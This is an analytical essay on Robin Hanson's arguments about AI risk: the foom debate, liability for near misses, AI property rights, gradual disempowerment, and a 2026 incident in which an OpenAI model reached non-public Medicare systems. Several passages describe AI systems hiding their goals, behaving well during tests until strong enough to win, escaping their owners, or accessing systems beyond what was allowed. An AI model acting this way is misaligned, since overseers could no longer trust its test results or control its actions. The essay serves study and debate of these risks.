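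He also thought a transition of about a decade would leave plenty of time for the ordinary testing of big computer systems to reveal alignment problems. Since the new chatbots were not self-improving agents with hidden intentions, he found it an odd moment to say that one of them might have killed everyone. Developers have since built such models into agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so that contrast is now less comforting. In an addition dated 7 March, Hanson accepted that programs trained to predict the next word might reach human-level performance, given enough data and hardware. To foom, they would also have to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures, an ability researchers have since begun to measure directly.

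Finally, Hanson said that supporters of large cuts in AI progress often reason that even a tiny chance of catastrophe justifies the cuts. He thought this assumed that the world would get the same progress later. He feared that it would not, because regulation born of vague fears had stopped promising technologies altogether, and he cited nuclear power as an example.

This argument applies fully to an indefinite shutdown. It works against a six-month pause only if the pause is likely to last longer, and the Future of Life Institute's admission about the timetable gives some reason to think so. The institute had a counterexample in the biologists of the 1970s, who halted experiments with recombinant DNA, agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975 and then resumed work. But the letter also cites human cloning and the modification of inheritable human genes as technologies on which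 society had "hit pause", and those pauses have lasted much longer.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson had worked out most of this in his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff use their tools to improve their tools. They keep the improvements to themselves until they can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

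The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart foresaw the future of computing better than almost anyone and had a skilled team using its tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

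Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not the brains that designed them. Evolution produced ever more complicated animals, and scientists produced ever better technology, but in both cases the process that did the improving stayed almost the same. An AI that could rewrite itself would remove this limit. He compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, so that the distance *x* grows steadily. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, then

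d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x*

and the distance grows exponentially. A process that was already exponential would accelerate even more sharply if its results fed back into it. As in 1998, Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to run away, depending now on whether the AI had passed some threshold of ability.

Hanson objected that in real growth dozens of factors develop together, including several feedback loops but also diminishing returns and other limits, and that the result is usually plain exponential growth. A model with only two factors that speed each other up can produce acceleration to infinity. He guessed that an AI would have to grow in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, to go from insignificance to world domination, and he understood Yudkowsky to expect this in about a week.

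Yudkowsky corrected the timetable. He pictured some years of work to reach the critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could build machines out of individual molecules, and more growth after that. A two-year foom would be enough for his argument. Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep such a secret for two years. He also said that testing could not guarantee that an AI had the right values. In 2023, Hanson's confidence in testing revived this old disagreement. Even a two-year foom would leave much less time for tests than the decade Hanson counted on.

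Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether improvements get harder to find around the human level. Yudkowsky argued that evolution got from apes to humans without exponentially more time for each step, and that human thinking still has many obvious flaws to correct. Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't teach anyone how to make a car.

Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning, at less than 1%. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. He was much less sure of his own growth forecast, and gave a 25% to 50% chance that the historical series would not continue. He approved of some people working on the foom scenario, and complained only that it took too much attention from others. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he defended his method by arguing that economic growth is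 the closest thing there is to broad growth in capability, so the concepts of economists who study it are the ones to apply.

### What language models did to the argument

Both men could claim some support for their views from language models. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, compares their predictions in the book with what had happened since.

| Question | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | Reviewer's verdict, 2023 |
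|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, Douglas Lenat's hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky right |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky probably right |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson right |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Usually | Hanson right |
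| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson right |
| Can a good design do without the knowledge people have built up? | Mostly | No | Unclear |

Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a 2008 desktop, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person. Modern deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that succeeded largely because it ran on graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computation used in leading training runs doubled about every six months. Researchers also settled on one main design, the transformer, so an improvement at one laboratory was soon useful to many others.

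In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players at the board game Go within days, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as proof that a good design could do without centuries of human knowledge. Hanson called it very small evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to do such things. GPT-4, which is far more general, learned from a large share of everything people have written, and this favours Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters.

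Yudkowsky also said that simple systems like GPT-3 had turned out even more general than he had predicted. The reviewer searched the book and found no clear version of that prediction. But Hanson made a related mistake in 2008, when he expected programs that could use Cyc to arrive well before programs that could use ordinary human writing. He also dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Both statements look wrong now, given what language models can do.

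The reviewer gave Hanson a slight lead overall. Others disputed this, and one reader remarked that a prediction whose outcome people still argue over may have been closer to astrology than forecasting. But the results that favour Hanson matter most for foom, because a small team can't easily race ahead of the world in secret if progress takes huge numbers of chips and good ideas spread quickly. Hanson's *Foom Update* had similarly argued in May 2022 that the best language models were not much better than the second and third best.

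His error about raw data also matters because, if one fairly simple method can learn almost anything, human-level AI may arrive much sooner than he expected, and the whole industry might then advance very quickly. Language models therefore weaken the case for a lone AI in a basement far more than the case for fast progress in general.

### Whether people would notice in time

A writer on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, answered Hanson's post in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, objecting mainly to his method. If asked whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity, the critic argued, people would work out what the blast does before deciding whether economic history was relevant. Nobody would object that economic transitions have always taken longer than an explosion. The critic could find no rule for when Hanson's trends apply, and suspected that one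 must first understand how a thing works to know which trend it belongs to.

This is a fair objection to using the trend alone, though nobody had a theory of self-improving AI comparable to physicists' understanding of bombs. Hanson made much the same reply in the comments. He wrote that the critic called his growth rates arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating them, and merely appealed to uncertainty. He found the scenario hard to take seriously because it piled up unlikely assumptions just because they were logically possible. The critic then argued that fairly simple designs for extremely capable planners must exist, so the path from current AI to the first of them need not be long. That is a reason to take the leap seriously, but it doesn't provide a growth rate either.

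The critic also had quick answers to several of the assumptions. A superintelligence could build its own productive economy, so it wouldn't need anyone else's. It could coordinate itself far better than a company can. And a very capable tool would need only a small modification to become an agent. Hanson objected that these answers all assume an AI that has already outgrown its rivals, so they don't explain why its owners failed to notice and control it while it was still growing.

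Another commenter replied that the owners could fail even if no superintelligence was involved. In early 2023 developers had no good measure of a model's dangerous abilities, and nothing that would automatically stop a training run when those abilities appeared. Even with a working automatic stop, managers might see a model that seemed fine and carry on, especially with a competitor close behind.

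Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would quickly investigate if unhappy customers began to leave. This is true, but it only catches faults that customers can see. Flaws in ordinary software can go undiscovered for years even when nobody is hiding them. Another reader recalled Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library that much of the internet relied on, which went undiscovered for about two years, and Log4Shell, which went unnoticed for about seven.

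A deceptive AI would be harder still to catch. If a system can tell that it is being tested and that failing would end its chance to pursue its goals, it has a reason to behave well during the test, whatever those goals are. Hanson had listed hidden intentions as one more thing that would have to go wrong, but his critics thought any sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would naturally hide them.

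Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 10% chance of being deceptive and that an honest system always passes its tests. If a deceptive system also always passes, even a decade of successful tests leaves the chance of deception at 10%. But if a deceptive system fails 5% of tests, independently each time, it has only about a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred in a row, and a system that passed them all would have less than a 0.1% chance of being deceptive.

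Hanson's decade is thus of little use unless people catch early systems deceiving clumsily before those systems learn to do it well. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave him some early support. It described how the model, when prompted, tricked a human worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Testers had seen the deception and published it, but the model was deceiving the worker, not the testers.

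### Takeover without foom

*What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Hanson, 2023) again treated foom as the central fear, and a LessWrong reader objected that many people who worry about AI have slower scenarios in mind. In one, no AI ever leaps ahead, but companies and governments hand over more and more of their work to systems that appear to do what they are told. The systems have somewhat different goals from their owners but gain nothing by revealing this early. By the time people realise, the AIs run too much of the economy for anyone to switch them off. Or nobody ever finds out, and organisations that still spend money on keeping people comfortable slowly lose to those that don't.

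None of the first four assumptions on Hanson's list is needed here. Earlier in his post, he does offer an answer, which is that when there are many separate ventures, a failed venture mainly hurts its owners and the people who depend on it. In his earlier essay *An Outside View of AI Control*, he argued that without foom the losses would be local, but conceded that "local" effects were reaching further as the world became more connected.

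But failures stay local only if they happen separately. One commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* pointed out that the world uses only three to five major operating-system kernels, browser engines and smartphone families, and expected one AI to take at least 40% of its market. If thousands of companies rely on copies of a few models, a hidden fault could appear in all of them at once. Convergence on shared designs supports Hanson's case against a lone runaway AI, but it also makes this danger worse.

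The 2023 review put Hanson's estimate of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%, but readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* noted that the two men define doom differently. If AIs gradually replaced humans and went on to settle the stars, Hanson might consider it a success and Yudkowsky a catastrophe. To protect biological humans during such a transition, Hanson relied on the institutions that already restrain powerful organisations, including property rights, competition and, in proposals he made later that spring, liability law.

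## Hanson's case for living with AI under law and markets, April 2023

In April 2023 the online magazine *Quillette* published *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson's fullest account of how people might live with machines more capable than themselves. He wrote it in reply to the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Hanson again dismissed foom as very unlikely, and spent most of the essay on a world in which many AIs improve quickly side by side. He hoped that people and independent AIs in that world could keep a lasting peace that rests more on law and trade than on human control.

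Hanson treated AIs partly as workers and partly as machines, both of which economists know how to analyse. He argued that AIs are not too strange for this, because most economic theory describes the abstract agents of game theory, who always make the best possible move. A very clever AI may fit such a theory better than a person. But the standard results about trade assume secure property, so much of his case depends on why AIs would leave human property alone.

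### Competition, customers and courts

Hanson called the most likely future "lawful capitalism". In this future, many organisations supply many AIs, and the best AI in each field has several rivals that are nearly as good. Change is fast but gradual. A company whose AI cheats its customers usually loses them to a competitor, and a company whose AI injures someone has to pay. Testing costs little compared with these losses, so companies test and monitor their systems closely.

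In that world, he argued, the companies that make AIs and their customers roughly choose the AIs' values. Those values show in everyday behaviour, and testers can look for surprises by putting a system in unusual situations. Mistakes mostly hurt the organisation that made them and its customers, so both have good reason to look for them. He was willing to extend liability law where a failure would hurt outsiders more than insiders.

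Companies can train a model towards good behaviour and check how it behaves, but they can't write values into it directly, so its values may only roughly match ours. A small mismatch that is a nuisance in a shopping assistant could be deadly in a system that runs a power grid. Hanson replied that people also share one another's values only roughly and deceive when they can get away with it, which is why organisations test for deception and watch more closely when circumstances change. The comparison holds as long as testers understand an AI about as well as an auditor understands an embezzler.

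He answered the fear of AI propaganda similarly. Teams of advertisers and video-game designers have outmatched individual minds for decades. If anything protects people, it is competition among persuaders and advice from others they trust. AIs can be both persuaders and trusted advisers, though the protection weakens if the two are copies of the same model.

Hanson also considered the fear that endless change might lead civilisation to a future nobody wants. He wrote that people could stop changing or create a central power strong enough to control change worldwide, and he conceded that this might be worth considering. But he didn't think AI was the underlying problem. That is hard to accept, because he also thought an AI economy might fit thousands of years' worth of change into one human lifetime.

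### AIs, owners and everyone else

Hanson divided the world into AIs (group A), those who own AIs and the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land (group B), and everyone else (group C). Almost everyone alive today is in group C, because the most valuable thing they own is their ability to work. If all three groups save at similar rates and lose similar amounts to theft, A and B grow richer relative to C as AIs become more valuable. Hanson wrote that if the change to an AI economy were sudden, most humans might starve without enough charity. He did not think a sudden change was the most likely outcome, but he thought it likely enough to plan for.

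To see how wages could fall so far, suppose an AI bookkeeper costs $2 an hour in chips and electricity and earns $30. Anyone entitled to run another copy can make $28 an hour from it, so people add copies until the wage is close to $2. Economists call a wage that barely covers a worker's upkeep a subsistence wage. Human bookkeepers then have to compete at that wage, which a person can't live on. The money saved goes to customers and to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as land and energy.

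Hanson argued that these low wages would limit what owners lost in a mild revolution, in which AIs might end their own slavery but leave other property alone. A worker who earns barely more than it costs to run isn't worth much to own. So he would leave free any AI that could plausibly resent slavery, since free workers might be better motivated and a revolt by enslaved AIs could kill a great many people. Humans could do well by owning other things.

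This works only if many suppliers can copy the best AIs. If three companies control them and limit the number of copies, wages stay high, and the companies would lose a lot by freeing the AIs. Somebody also has to pay for training. *The case for AI property rights* accepts that companies would have to persuade their AIs to hand over wages to cover the costs of training and running them. An AI earning subsistence wages could cover its running costs but would have almost nothing left to repay the cost of its training.

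How people make an AI also affects what it would resent. In a later post, *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson wrote that keeping digital minds servile looks a lot like slavery to him. One reader replied with the example of someone who by nature wants nothing more than to clean houses for almost no pay. If designers can deliberately make minds like that, Hanson's warning about resentment doesn't apply to those minds, though whether it is right to make them is a separate question.

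### Insurance against losing most jobs

Hanson's remedy for group C was insurance. Some people hope that governments will tax local AI activity and pay everyone a basic income, but Hanson pointed out that AI wealth might gather in a few parts of the world, which would leave other governments with little to tax. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* he set out a plan that needs no insurance company:

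1. Define the event. He suggested a fall in the share of adults who work or look for work, from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before some fixed date.
2. Collect assets that should keep their value whether or not the event happens, such as global index funds of shares, bonds and property.
3. Split each unit of these assets into two claims. One turns into the whole unit if the event happens by the date, and the other turns into the whole unit if it doesn't.
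4. Sell the first kind of claim to workers and the second to investors.
5. As the date approaches, workers switch to claims with later dates.

Exactly one of the two claims will pay, so for an asset *A* and an event *E* their prices must add up to the price of the asset:

*p*(*A*) = *p*(*A* if *E*) + *p*(*A* if not *E*)

Suppose a $100 unit of index funds is split into two claims, worth $3 and $97. A worker who spends $3,000 on the first kind gets $100,000 of index funds if robots take most jobs, and nothing otherwise. An investor who pays $97 for the second kind gets the $100 unit if robots don't take most jobs, a bonus of about 3%. Nobody has to trust an insurer to stay solvent, because the assets already exist. A worker who loses a job early can sell the claims, which will have risen in price if mass job loss looks likely.

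Hanson also wanted to use the prices as a public forecast of when robots might take most jobs, but the forecast would be rough. For example, if investors care only about expected returns, and think the event has a 1% chance but expect the funds to be worth ten times as much if it happens, the workers' claim will cost about 9% of the unit's price.

Hanson put the cost of the insurance at about $300 a year for a worker who earns $30,000 and faces a 1% annual risk. But at those odds $300 buys only $30,000 of cover, or one year's wages. Replacing the wage permanently at a 5% return would take $600,000, and that much cover would cost $6,000 a year. The $300 policy would be enough only if the payout then grew very quickly, as it might in the boom Hanson expected.

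His definition of the event also leaves gaps, since workers would get nothing if the same fall took fifteen years or stopped at 12%. One critic complained that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment made society worse. Hanson answered that society would worsen less if more people had insurance. He had long described the idea to people worried about AI, but none of them had tried to set it up. He thought most of the work might be overturning regulations that stop anyone from selling such claims to workers.

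### What $100,000 would become

Hanson was much more hopeful about people who already own assets, because he expected the economy to double every few months after its next transition. Suppose a retired teacher has $100,000 in assets that double every quarter. After two years, or eight quarters, she has

$100,000 × 2^8 = $25.6 million

She could lose much of this and still be rich. Hanson expected the AIs that ran most businesses to take some of it as agency rents, since distant owners could not see exactly what the AIs were doing. If the AIs kept half of every quarter's gain, her assets would grow by 50% a quarter and reach about $2.6 million. Her share of the economy would meanwhile fall to a tenth of what it was at the start, and to a hundredth after two more years at this rate.

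Hanson accepted relative decline of this sort. He wrote that humans might live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilisation, and that many critics would object to this even if the AIs had earned their positions fairly. He found no support in the economic literature for the fear that agency rents grow with the gap in intelligence between owner and agent. But economists have studied only humans and human organisations, so this isn't very reassuring about much wider gaps.

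Relative wealth also decides who gets things that remain scarce. If the teacher's flat costs $20,000 a year to rent, her original $100,000 pays for five years. If rents grow 256-fold along with the economy, $25.6 million would still pay for five years, but $2.6 million would pay for only six months.

The calculation also assumes that old assets keep pace with the economy. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that in the industrial revolution, industrialists who started with much less capital rapidly overtook the landowners, because factories earned more than land and were easier to multiply. If AI creates new kinds of capital, a fund of today's shares may miss much of the growth. The teacher also has to keep her title to the assets throughout. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that somebody seizes them, her chance of still having them after two years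 is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

### Why AIs might respect human property

Hanson also described a "grabbier" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies takes other assets as well as the AIs' freedom. Most humans might then die by violence or starvation. He conceded that such revolutions have happened before and "remain possible, with or without AI". Any coalition might try one if it thought it temporarily had enough force. For example, working adults today could kill all the retirees and take their savings.

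Many people think altruism and moral principle prevent grabby revolutions, and fear AIs because AIs may have neither. Hanson expected designers to make AIs think roughly like humans, so that they would fit into jobs humans now do. But he put more weight on fear of the law and of social disapproval. He said economists mainly use these fears to explain why people obey the law. People who start a grabby revolution should also worry that it will make the next one easier, and that they may be its victims. For that reason, even very powerful organisations usually look for broad support and some assurance of peace afterwards.

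*The case for AI property rights* adds that violent seizure of property would damage the economy even for those who escaped it. If owners expect to lose what they have, they stop working and investing, and there is less for anyone to buy. AIs that owned property would also have something to lose by rebelling. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, describes the kind of world these rights are meant to protect. For decades, AIs need human partners and become part of the human property system. By about 2100, they do nearly all the work, and people live on income from land and companies.

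The retirees are a poor example for Hanson, though. Workers protect retired people's property partly because they expect to retire themselves, and no AI expects to become human. The AIs could agree to treat human property as a special case, so that taking it would not make their own less secure. European settlers took land from native peoples in many countries while respecting one another's deeds.

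His forecast of subsistence wages also weakens the deterrent. An AI that earns just enough to keep running owns very little, so it has little to lose in a revolt apart from its existence. The AIs with the most reason to defend property are those that have grown rich, perhaps through patience or agency rents, and they might be a minority.

People could also lose their property lawfully. Some economists favour a tax on the value of land today because nobody can move land to avoid it. Such a tax could ruin someone whose flat stands where a data-centre operator would pay to put several hundred racks of servers. A coalition that could write the law could therefore force the owner out without breaking it.

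### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) turned this weakness into a general argument against relying on existing institutions. It assumes no foom and no conspiracy among AIs. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them openly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. According to the paper, this dependence matters more than most people realize, and they overlook it because it has always been there.

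Consumer spending was about 70% of American GDP, and workers' pay had stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century, so businesses mostly sold things to people who earned money by producing them. Governments have needed educated workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a practical reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who can refuse an order. If AIs do the work, supply the tax revenue and guard the rulers, all of this dependence on people weakens at once.

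The closest real example that Kulveit and colleagues offered is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded mainly by revenue from resources such as oil. Such governments can buy the loyalty of soldiers and the elite, and have less need to listen to people they hardly tax. The comparison supports the direction of the argument, but not its most extreme conclusions. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still taxes its citizens and depends on their work, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither their taxes nor their work.

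Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off while AIs take over a growing share of economic decisions. Hanson was already prepared to accept this milder outcome. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, as in the example of the teacher's rent, or businesses might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use. Entertainment might still be nearly free.

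Each safeguard can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits to support everyone, citizens come to depend on a government that depends less on them. Hanson's insurance has an advantage here because people would own a global portfolio directly and would not need their own government to decide each year to pay them. But governments and courts still decide whether a claim on that portfolio is valid. Kulveit and colleagues noted that states have seized property many times even when they needed their people.

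Hanson's best answer is that AIs would want courts and property law for dealing with one another, whether or not those institutions needed human labour. This explains why property law might survive, but not why it would go on covering humans. Kulveit and colleagues could not show that humans would lose that protection either. They described pressures without estimating their strength, and admitted that nobody has a good outside measure of how well many institutions serve people.

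People who accept both arguments have reason to secure ownership and political rights early, while governments and businesses still need them.

### Paying for near misses

Hanson's other remedy addressed harm that AI companies cause to outsiders. In *Foom Liability* he wanted a policy that would be useful if foom was a serious risk and impose little burden if it wasn't, so that people could support it without first agreeing on how likely foom was. The policy also avoids the problem that nobody can sue after an extinction.

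Foom requires many things to go wrong together, so Hanson thought there should be many near misses for every complete disaster. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners without being capable enough to do lasting damage. If companies have to pay heavily for such accidents, and more the closer an accident comes to the worst case, they will also work to prevent the worst case.

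He wanted the liability to be strict. A driver pays for an accident only if the driver was careless, but someone who uses dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for any harm it does, because it is hard to say how much care would have been enough. Owners would also need insurance, to prove that they could pay. The damages *D* would be

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *H* is the harm to the victims and *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to it. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived someone intentionally, had owners who monitored it negligently, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property. Lawmakers would choose *M*, which must be above zero, and *F*, which must be above one. If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2, an accident that does $10 million of harm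 and meets three conditions costs the company $88 million. With all eight it costs $2.8 billion.

Yudkowsky, who agreed with Hanson on little else about AI, said he could see such a regime "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide. Max More also supports using liability law for AI harms. Another supporter, in a post also called *foom liability*, at first took the plan for something close to a total ban on human-level AI. On reflection, this supporter preferred it to any likely pause, and wanted the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. The supporter thought whoever had to pay would study the risks more carefully than politicians would.

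Legal scholars have developed similar ideas. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposed changing the law so that people could sue AI companies over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the same reason as Hanson for extra damages in near misses: no court could enforce a judgment after the catastrophe.

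The size of the damages is a problem. If one near miss in ten thousand would have killed all eight billion people, and a court values each life at $10 million, the company should pay $8 trillion for every near miss. That is about eighty times the largest policy the supporter suggested, and no insurer could cover it. Lower damages would still make companies more careful, but less careful than the danger warrants by this calculation.

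The scheme also depends on near misses happening before a disaster does. A company might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making large ones less likely. If an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, there may be no near misses to punish.

Hanson's wish to free AIs creates another problem, which he did not address in either piece. Strict liability requires an owner who can pay damages, but a free AI on a subsistence wage would have no owner and could not pay them itself. Lawmakers could make it buy insurance before working, which would add the premium to its cost of living. Insurers would then in effect decide which AIs could work.

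### The Australian Medicare breach

Hanson's case relies on companies noticing their AIs' failures and paying for them. An incident in June 2026 was a small test of this. An OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia reached parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government says those parts were not public. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither side had evidence that the model had seen any patient's records.

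OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach caused more anger than the damage did. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that the company waited nearly three months, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) described officials as furious. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Albanese raised the matter in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It added that the incident might have compromised three other government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that showed delays in Canberra as well.

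OpenAI did find out and tell the government, which partly supports Hanson's case, and the harm was minor, as he would expect of most failures. But the timing is a problem for his case, because either OpenAI's monitoring was poor and much of the 84 days passed before it noticed, or it noticed early and had too little reason to hurry. The injured party was a foreign government that had not asked the model to do anything, so no unhappy customer could take business elsewhere. OpenAI came under public pressure only after the incident became known.

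Hanson wanted extra liability for this kind of case, so it supports his remedy better than it supports his confidence in the market. It also shows how much the amount owed depends on the numbers in his formula. Suppose the harm was $100,000, and a court found that the model had acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks and had owners who monitored it negligently. With *M* at $1 million and *F* at 2, OpenAI would owe $8.8 million, a small sum for a company of its size. With *F* at 10, it would owe $1.1 billion.

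A penalty of that size would get a company's attention, but it would also give the company a strong reason to keep quiet. OpenAI knew about this breach before its victim did, and companies will often know before the victim when their AI does something nobody asked for. None of Hanson's eight conditions covers an owner who conceals an incident or reports it late. Adding a ninth condition for such owners would at least make concealing an incident cost them more than disclosing it, if the incident was later discovered.

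## AIs as descendants and the charge of prejudice, 2023 to 2025

Even if Hanson's courts, markets and insurance all worked, AIs would end up running civilisation, and their values might slowly become nothing like ours. Hanson thought we would face this problem even without AI. In an April 2023 blog post, he argued that most fear of AI is really fear of the future, whose inhabitants will be strange to us either way.

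### Unaligned grandchildren

His argument has three premises:

1. Human cultures are very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. Technological and economic change will probably speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and habits even without AI. By the standard people apply to machines, those descendants will be "unaligned". If the change is fast enough, they will also arrive while their ancestors are still alive, and be more powerful than them.

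At its present rate of growth, the economy doubles twice in thirty years. At fifty times the speed, it would double a hundred times. By Hanson's figures for past growth, the world economy has doubled at most about thirty times since farming began. If culture really keeps pace with the economy, a mother and a child born when she was thirty would then have less in common than an office worker and a Stone Age hunter.

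Hanson then identified three differences between this and foom. Foom's descendants would be made of metal and mathematics, which he doubted could matter much. Foom would also happen much faster. Finally, a single AI that conquered everyone would be less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans, although he admitted that nobody could count on such respect in a very fast human future either. He argued that anyone who thought AIs far more dangerous must also think human descendants far less likely to kill their elders, however fast culture changed, and he asked readers how sure they were of that.

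### What Hanson meant by "othering"

Hanson had already written in *Quillette* that people "other" AIs partly out of prejudice against metal minds and partly out of fear of change. He developed the charge after a forecasting study prompted him to record more than a dozen conversations about AI risk that spring. In the study, the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 0.38%. Hanson had heard a rumour that the researchers also studied nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, and that AI was the only topic on which long discussion failed to close the gap between experts and superforecasters.

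Hanson (2023), in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, proposed that most of the disagreement about AI risk comes from differences in how partial people are to humans over AIs. People who are partial to their own race or sex tend to think worse of the other group's motives and abilities, and to see its members as all alike. He thought people who worry about AI treat AIs the same way, expecting them to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring with one another. In his view, they also tend to believe that a fixed human core will limit how far people change, that reason drives most changes in human values, and that goodwill keeps the peace among humans, whereas Hanson credits law and competition.

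Hanson's evidence is that these opinions go together, which he said would otherwise be puzzling. A belief about engineering explains some of the pattern more simply. Anyone who believes that training shapes an AI's behaviour without fixing its goals will expect AIs to be both stranger and more deceptive. That belief wouldn't explain why the same people also expect human values to change slowly, so Hanson may have found something. But he relied on his impression of the conversations and measured nothing. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), a blog post that credits Hanson with clarifying the choices, also gives a guess, perhaps 10%, for the share of the AI safety dispute that comes from differences in values.

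### Mind children

Hanson traces the partiality to evolution, which he says taught people to fear strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), he argued that this instinct misfires on AIs because they don't exist yet as rivals, and when they do they will be "literally our descendants". He counts as "genes" whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and that person's descendants, and wrote that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argued that developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, art, law and democracy, which those AIs will pass on to the AIs they help to build.

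Hanson compared AIs to space settlers. He thought it would plainly be a mistake to forbid people to leave Earth on the grounds that settlers would eventually outnumber the people who stayed and might kill them. His reasons were that nobody lives in space yet and that the settlers would be everyone's descendants. He wrote that AIs are also descendants, who spread out into the space of possible minds.

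In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased two of the spring conversations. In one, Hanson explains what he thinks parents owe such children. In his view, we raise children to resemble us but let them choose some of what they become. He expects it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, or had put off building any for twenty years to think about it.

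*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of how ideas spread by copying), disputed the word "descendants", which Hanson's argument relies on heavily. A couple whose only heirs are AIs have passed on jokes and laws but none of their DNA, and DNA produced the instinct to look after one's young. Hanson's claim that hostility to AIs is "a huge evolutionary mistake" is also awkward for him. In May he had told people to distrust this hostility because of its evolutionary origin, but in August he appealed to what natural selection favors. That appeal may trouble someone who opposes AIs only out of instinct, but a person who just wants her children to live needs no evolutionary justification.

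The space analogy also fails because settlers on Mars would use land that nobody else was using, while AIs would start out on Earth and need the same land and electricity as everyone else. Hanson accepted that rivalry might make sense once both groups existed, and anyone who foresees that rivalry has a reason to think about it before creating the AIs.

### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gave the most careful answer to the charge of prejudice in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). He agreed that worry about AI is a fear of an uncontrolled other, and that the wish to control such others has a bad history. He also thought people who worry about AI pay too little attention to how they might wrong the AIs.

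He first addressed what he considered misunderstandings. Yudkowsky and his allies don't mind that AIs run on silicon, and are generally happy to care about the welfare of any AI that can feel. But some differences justify fear. People may reasonably keep power away from someone who likes to murder, for example. Every moral view draws lines somewhere, or nobody could explain why a person may own a laptop but not a slave.

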